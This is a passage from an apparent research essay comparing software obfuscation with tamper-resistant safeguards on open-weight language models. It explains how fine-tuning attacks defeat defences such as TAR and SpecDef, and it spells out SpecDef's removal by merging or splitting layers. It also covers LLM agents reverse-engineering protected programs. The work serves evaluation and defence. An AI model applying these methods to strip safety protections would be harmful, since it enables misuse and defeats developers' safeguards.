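An attacker can retry cheaply. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step attack on TAR takes about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor running 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 37 minutes, so ten tries would take about six hours and cost around $60 at an assumed $10 an hour.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If an attack fails because its learning rate is far too low, changing the seed won't help. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy with refusals because the model either answers or doesn't. A novice may find it harder to judge whether a model's virology answers are correct, but could test the model on WMDP, a public benchmark.

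The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a few failed attacks. An attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row 51% of the time and five times in a row 33% of the time. Even an attack that works 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row. To rule out a success rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 failed runs in a row. Five seeds were enough to show that RepNoise and TAR could fail, but five failed attacks would have been poor evidence that either was safe.

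Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result for the defence over several seeds. Publishing the number of runs and the share that succeeded would also help, because the worst of 50 runs is a much harder test than the worst of three.

Seeds work differently in obfuscation, where the randomness is often in the defender's tool. Someone who buys a protected program can't re-run the vendor's obfuscator to get a weaker copy, although they might get one by buying several copies if each is different. An average over many protected copies is therefore more useful to a vendor than an average over attack runs is to the developer of an open-weight model.

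### Shared code, released models and common tools

Qi and colleagues could do this work because both teams had published their code and models. With the code, they could confirm the original numbers and find the faults in the tests. They also knew they were attacking the designers' own defence, because they used the released weights. If they had broken their own rebuilt version of TAR instead, the designers could have replied that the rebuild was faulty.

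Sharing code also spreads any mistakes in it. Anyone who ran the RepNoise test as published would have repeated the filler fault and the fixed order of examples, and the matching numbers would have looked like confirmation of the original result.

A different drawback of released weights is that they come from a single training run of the defence. TAR's training involves random choices, so another run with the same settings might produce a stronger or weaker model. Repeated tests of one released model can't show this variation. The survey found the same omission in 40% of goodware obfuscation papers, which tested only one protected copy of each program. Designers also don't always release every model. When Qi and colleagues did their tests, TAR's designers had released only the biology models for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the chemistry and cybersecurity versions, which had the best published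 results, did not get the same scrutiny.

Hossain and colleagues describe the field as having a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". Their toolkit, TamperBench, fixes much of this. It gives everyone the same attacks, tests and scoring, uses Hugging Face's training software, and requires users to state every setting of an attack. It also supports warm-up and limits on the size of updates, the kind of stabilising measures that defeated TAR. It searches over many settings and keeps the most harmful result, as an attacker who can try again would.

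The best result from 40 different settings doesn't show how often the winning setting works. Someone has to repeat that setting with new seeds to find out. A fault in a shared toolkit would affect every result that depends on it, and comparing those results wouldn't reveal the fault. So teams that write their own attack code are still needed, even though their results are harder to compare.

The toolkit will also change as people add attacks and fix errors, so papers will need to name the version they used, which most papers using Tigress failed to do. The toolkit can test defences that remove or withhold knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues have so far used it only to measure refusals, so their results can't settle the disagreements over TAR's biology scores.

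## Where protected programs and open-weight models are alike and where they differ

The pitfalls in obfuscation papers are a useful guide to testing model safeguards only if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are alike has four premises:

1. The attacker can see and change everything.
2. The defender can't intervene after release.
3. Protection only buys delay.
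4. The easiest route of attack decides how well a protection works.

The four hold to different degrees in the two fields, so a test that misleads people about an obfuscator may not mislead them about a safeguard for the same reasons.

### Full access

Protected programs and open-weight models are most alike in the access an attacker has, since he or she can copy, read and alter every instruction in a program and every number in a model. A skilled reader can work out what a program's parts are for because people wrote it, but an attacker learns very little from reading a model's weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

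Attacks on open-weight models take so little skill largely because the attacker doesn't need to read the weights. Training software calculates how to change each weight to make a wanted answer more probable. No such calculation exists for programs. An attacker can't give a tool 64 examples of a word processor running without a licence and have it compute which instructions to alter.

### Intervention after release

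Software companies can often intervene by releasing a new version, or by changing a key and having their servers reject the old one. They can also sue. Denuvo, which makes copy protection for video games, sued in September 2026 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). None of these measures recalls a copy that someone has already cracked, but they can protect the next version or game.

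The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version too. But as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, the correction only helps if the people who use the model adopt it, and an attacker has no reason to. Leaving an attack out of the tests is therefore more serious for models than for programs, because an obfuscation vendor can respond to an overlooked attack in the next update, while a model developer has to find it before release.

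### The value of delay

A game publisher that earns much of its money in the first month benefits from protection that lasts a month. Delay is harder to value for a model with dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge doesn't go out of date like a new game. The delay is useful if people use the time to prepare, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Society therefore already gets some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, and a safeguard that takes a day to remove hardly adds to that warning time.

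Obfuscators also aim to make attacks unprofitable. That works on a software pirate who hopes to earn money, but someone planning a terrorist attack isn't trying to make a profit. Making attacks more expensive or difficult may still stop attackers who have little money or skill.

### The easiest route

The quickest way to make a crack can differ from the most convenient one for its users, as happened in 2026 with Denuvo, a commercial protection system for games. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* describes a wave of "hypervisor bypasses" that let pirates play protected games on the day of release. A hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and can control what the programs above it see, so the pirates did not need to patch Denuvo's checks. But players had to switch off Windows security features to use these bypasses, and many preferred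 the older kind of crack, which patches the checks.

De Sutter notes that attackers rarely undo an obfuscation completely and more often work around it. AI agents do the same. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had agents look for hidden behaviour in compiled programs. An early version of one program still contained the name of the hidden behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the trigger with a text search.

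The premise holds for models as well, since some defences against fine-tuning fail against prompts. But someone who wants a model's help with chemistry can download a different model with weaker safeguards, whereas a pirate who wants a particular game has to get past that game's protection. A safeguard therefore matters most on a model that is more capable than the unprotected alternatives, and testing a defence on one model alone can't show how much difference it would make.

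### An asset that may be absent

A protected program has to contain its asset to use it. If a video player decrypts films on the customer's machine, the key has to be in memory at some point, however well the obfuscator has disguised it. But a language model can write letters and debug code without knowing any virology, so its developer can filter virology out of the training data. Obfuscation has no equivalent, because a program without its key doesn't work.

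However, an attacker can teach a model using outside data. A key that an attacker extracts by running a program was in the program, but when a fine-tuned model answers questions about virology, the answers may have come from the original weights, the attacker's data, or both. The closest software equivalent is a competitor writing a new version of a secret algorithm without looking at the original, which would not count as a failure of the obfuscator.

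This makes it easier to misread a measurement of strength, which is why the relearning experiments needed comparison models and training data that didn't contain the answers. It also means a method can remove everything it was supposed to and still not prevent the harm.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Software protection can keep something secret (confidentiality) or unaltered (integrity). Unlearning mainly aims at confidentiality, and refusal training mainly aims at integrity. The obfuscation survey left out work purely about integrity, so its lessons apply less directly to refusal training.

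De Sutter repeats a list of four goals that attackers of obfuscated programs may have: locating data, locating a function, extracting code, or understanding the program. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals doesn't need to do any of these, so potency has no clear meaning for refusals. A model's refusal rate before an attack shows only that the safeguard is present, and nearly all evidence of its strength has to come from tests of resilience.

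Programs can also check themselves for tampering, which models can't do. A code guard is a routine that checks whether other parts of the program have changed and stops the program if they have. Weights are data and can't run a check on themselves, and the attacker controls the software that runs them. The closest equivalent for models is TAR's approach of making the model train badly when someone alters it.

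The distinction affects how much damage an attack can do and still count as a success. An attacker who has extracted a key no longer needs the program, but one who has removed a licence check wants it to keep working. Likewise, an attacker who wants to recover one unlearned fact may not mind if the model becomes bad at mathematics, but one who wants a model that no longer refuses requests probably would. TamperBench's limit on lost ability therefore suits tests of refusals better than tests of unlearning.

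### Language models as reverse engineers

Attacks on models are mostly automated, so an attacker can repeat them with little effort. Reverse engineering, working out how a program functions without its source code, has long depended on skilled people. That difference is shrinking quickly because language models can now do much of the reverse engineering.

Early tests had mixed results. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) generated more than two million obfuscated variants of 2,092 short solutions to programming problems. It tested how well nine language models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, could make the obfuscated code readable again. Under the severe "Level-6" obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 63% on a measure of how well the result preserved the original's meaning, while a model trained specifically for deobfuscation scored 58%. Because the programs were so small, these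 figures are weak evidence about commercial software. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading variable names and control-flow flattening still hindered language models, much as they hinder people, though models trained to reason at length did better.

Newer models can match good human analysts on at least some tasks. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two compact programs that people had already analysed in an earlier study with 48 participants. The programs were a server with its own network protocol and an encrypted file manager. Each analysis could earn up to seven points for understanding, and each model tried each program five times. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within a point of the best human group on both programs or did better, and the models were far faster. (Kimi K3 is itself an open-weight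 model.)

Two programs are a very small sample, though, and neither tested heavy obfuscation. The best models also read large parts of a program at once and seldom went back. Doria and colleagues checked whether this approach would work on 4,000 real programs. Between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs in each group were too long for a model that can take in a million tokens.

Spence and colleagues ran a much harder test. Two of them, Xiangyu Qi and Eric Wallace, had earlier led the studies of TAR and gpt-oss respectively. The team wrote 19 programs, averaging about 16,900 lines, from scratch so that no model could have seen them during training. They also wrote 44 protections, more than half of which have no public implementation. They used these to build 262 compiled programs with six tasks each.

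The protections cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and weaker models' scores dropped to almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra mostly kept its score, though each point cost 1.5 times as much. With four attempts per program, it succeeded at least once 99.2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had no spending limit and no restrictions on cybersecurity work, which may explain part of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, the result suggests that a strong enough model can get through protections that seriously hindered its predecessor.

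Removing function and variable names from a program reduced the agents' performance more than compiler optimisation did, which is consistent with the finding that misleading names lead models to make mistakes. Removing names may therefore be an easy countermeasure, although it may stop working as models improve.

Automated attackers remove one of the main difficulties in measuring obfuscation. Researchers can give the same agent a protected and an unprotected copy of a program, repeat the test and compare the costs in dollars. The longest experiment with human experts had no unprotected copy for comparison. But results from automated attackers become outdated quickly, so a paper should name the model and its budget, just as it should name the version of a disassembler.

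Averaging over repeated attempts can mislead in tests of protected software, as it can in tests of open-weight models. An attacker can run an agent four times and use the attempt that works, so the agent's average score understates the danger, just as an average over random seeds does for models. Spence and colleagues stress that picking out the correct attempt remains difficult. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A pirate can see at once whether a game starts, but may struggle to tell which of four descriptions of a secret algorithm is right.

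Defenders can use language models too. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) presents a system that rewrites programs to make their weaknesses harder for language models to spot. Developing its rules took about 433 hours and $731. Applying them to 40 programs cost an average of $1.94 and usually took about 12 minutes per program. A software company could afford to reapply the rules for every release.

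### Copies and shared attacks

Diversification, which gives every customer a slightly different copy of a program, appears in 33 of the 571 papers that De Sutter and colleagues surveyed. A model developer could do something similar by giving each user a differently scaled but equivalent set of weights. This would achieve very little, because an attacker can share the whole altered model instead of instructions for altering it.

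Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who can't fine-tune a model can download one of these. Software is similar in this respect, because pirates also share complete cracked games, and diversification doesn't stop them. Diversification helps more when a program has to contact the company's server, which can reject copies identified as stolen.

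Attack tools spread in the same way for protected programs and open-weight models. De Sutter criticises the original definition of resilience for counting the time it takes to write a deobfuscator but ignoring that everyone can use the tool once its author publishes it. The effort that matters is therefore that of the first capable person willing to share the result. This makes averages over attackers less informative in both cases, and it is a reason not to treat experiments with students as a measure of how long a protection will last.

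The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power both to fine-tune and to run, so the risk of someone misusing an altered frontier model comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. This barrier does not apply to smaller models.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers largely lack access to the strongest commercial obfuscators, partly because of licence terms. Many techniques common in commercial products have no mature public version, so Spence and colleagues wrote more than 27,000 lines of code for their protections.

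Outsiders can still study what a commercial obfuscator produces, however, at least in the versions they can get hold of. *OASIF* (2026), a paper on training language models to read obfuscated code, includes a test on programs protected with three commercial tools (Code Virtualizer, Themida and VMProtect). All three use virtualisation, and the test measures how many of the invented processor's instructions a model can work out.

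A released model is much easier to study because anyone can download and attack it. This helps a good deal with second-party testing. For example, outside researchers published their attacks on TAR in the same year as the original TAR paper. This openness may partly explain the long list of broken model defences, since people can't find and publish an obfuscator's failures if nobody is allowed to test it.

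### Rewriting weights without changing behaviour

Obfuscation is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, while most model defences change a model's behaviour at least slightly. The closest equivalent to obfuscation for a model is spectral deformation (SpecDef), which *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced to make a model hard to fine-tune.

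Each table of weights stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. SpecDef enlarges the biggest singular values in a few layers by a large factor α, then inserts an extra layer after each one that shrinks the result by the same factor. With a single weight of 2 and α = 10,000, it would replace

2 × x with 0.0001 × (20,000 × x)

The output is the same, but if a training update now raises the small weight by 0.0001, the output doubles from 2x to 4x. Updates of ordinary size therefore overshoot and wreck the model.

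The attacker can lower the learning rate to avoid this. In the standard theory, a safe learning rate is 1/L, where L measures the curvature of the training error as a function of the weights. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on L that grows in proportion to the enlarged singular value. If α is large enough, the safe learning rate is too small for the updates to have any useful effect. Many language models stop learning at rates below about 0.000001.

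They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. The table gives the average number of updates an attacker needed to raise accuracy on WMDP's biology questions above 60%, at four learning rates. They stopped each attack after about 510 updates.

| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
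| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR still held accuracy to about 31% at the end, so testing only at that rate would have made it look excellent. A model "collapsed" if its prediction error on text at least doubled, which the team counts as a success for the defence. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on four general tests by at most one percentage point, even with α set to a billion.

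A factor that is too small can make a model easier to attack than the original. At the lowest learning rate tried, attackers needed an average of 580 updates to reach the target score on the original 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, but only about 16 with α = 1,000. Raising α to 10,000 made training collapse every time. A developer who chose the factor without testing it could therefore release a weakened model.

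Rosati and colleagues are frank about how to undo the defence. An attacker who finds the added layer can multiply it into the layer before it, which in the example turns 0.0001 × 20,000 back into 2. In De Sutter's terms, SpecDef has very little stubbornness. A developer might try to disguise the added layers, but the paper proves that a more general attack would still work. The attacker splits each enlarged table into k tables, each with a largest singular value of

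M^(1/k)

where M is the original largest value. If M is 10,000 and k is 4, each table has a value of only 10, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. With five protected layers, this takes 15 additional layers. If the defender raises M to 100 million, the attacker needs eight tables in place of four. The model gets bigger and slower to train, but the attacker's costs grow far more slowly than the defender's factor. The experiments agreed with this, although the team had only enough computing power to try it on one protected layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

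SpecDef works like obfuscation in that it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Its purpose is closer to tamperproofing, because it makes the model harder to change and doesn't hide any knowledge. It could be useful against someone who runs a standard fine-tuning script without understanding why it fails. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between preventing accidental misuse and stopping motivated attackers, and SpecDef offers little security against such attackers. They also designed an attack on their own defence, which very few obfuscation papers do.

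SpecDef slows all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning, so a hospital or a small language community couldn't easily adapt the model to its needs. The usual tests of general ability don't measure this drawback, even though adaptation is one of the main reasons to release a model's weights. A fair evaluation would also have to measure how well the protected model learns a harmless task.

Other researchers obfuscate weights to keep the weights themselves secret. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) deals with companies that put a model on customers' devices but don't want anyone to copy it. Some of the model's protection depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the device's processor. The paper tests an attack on five such schemes, then a defence against it. The goal is confidentiality in the ordinary software sense,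 and the survey's advice applies to it almost unchanged. Keeping weights secret is irrelevant for an open-weight model, whose developer has already released them.

### A program whose secret is on a server

Suppose a company keeps its pricing formula on its own server. The program on the customer's machine sends order details to the server and gets a price back. An attacker with full control of the program still can't see the formula, because it isn't in the program. The company can also limit the number of requests, block suspicious customers or change the formula. Two premises of the analogy therefore fail, because the attacker can't see everything and the defender can intervene.

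This program has more in common with a closed model than with an open-weight one. An attacker could send thousands of orders and work out a formula that gives similar prices, or write a substitute for the server. Testing the local program with a disassembler would give the protection a perfect but meaningless score. A useful test would measure how many requests an attacker needs and check whether the company would notice them. The survey is little help here because it covers only secrets embedded in software that companies distribute.

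### A model trained on filtered data

A model trained on filtered data is similar in that the attacker's copy lacks the dangerous knowledge. But the attacker can try to add that knowledge without going through a server, so nobody can count the attempts, limit them or respond to them. Unlike the company with the pricing formula, the developer of a filtered model also can't give trusted users the missing knowledge while keeping it from others. Putting the relevant papers in a filtered model's prompt is rather like writing a substitute server, and it worked in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

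The premise about delay still applies, but most of the delay has to come from finding good data. The learning rate can also greatly change the apparent result. In the SpecDef paper's comparison, the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model reached only 47.6% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, but at 0.00003 it passed 60% after an average of 126 updates. It started at 40.8%, so it had less far to go than most of the unlearned models. Rosati and colleagues later found that rescaling the weights could erase or reverse the filtered model's disadvantage in learning speed.

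The attacker's data may have supplied the knowledge, and ordinary biology that the filter rightly left in may have made that knowledge easier to learn. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the attacker's data as systematically as they vary the learning rate, with datasets ranging from the results of a novice's quick web search to a collection chosen by experts.
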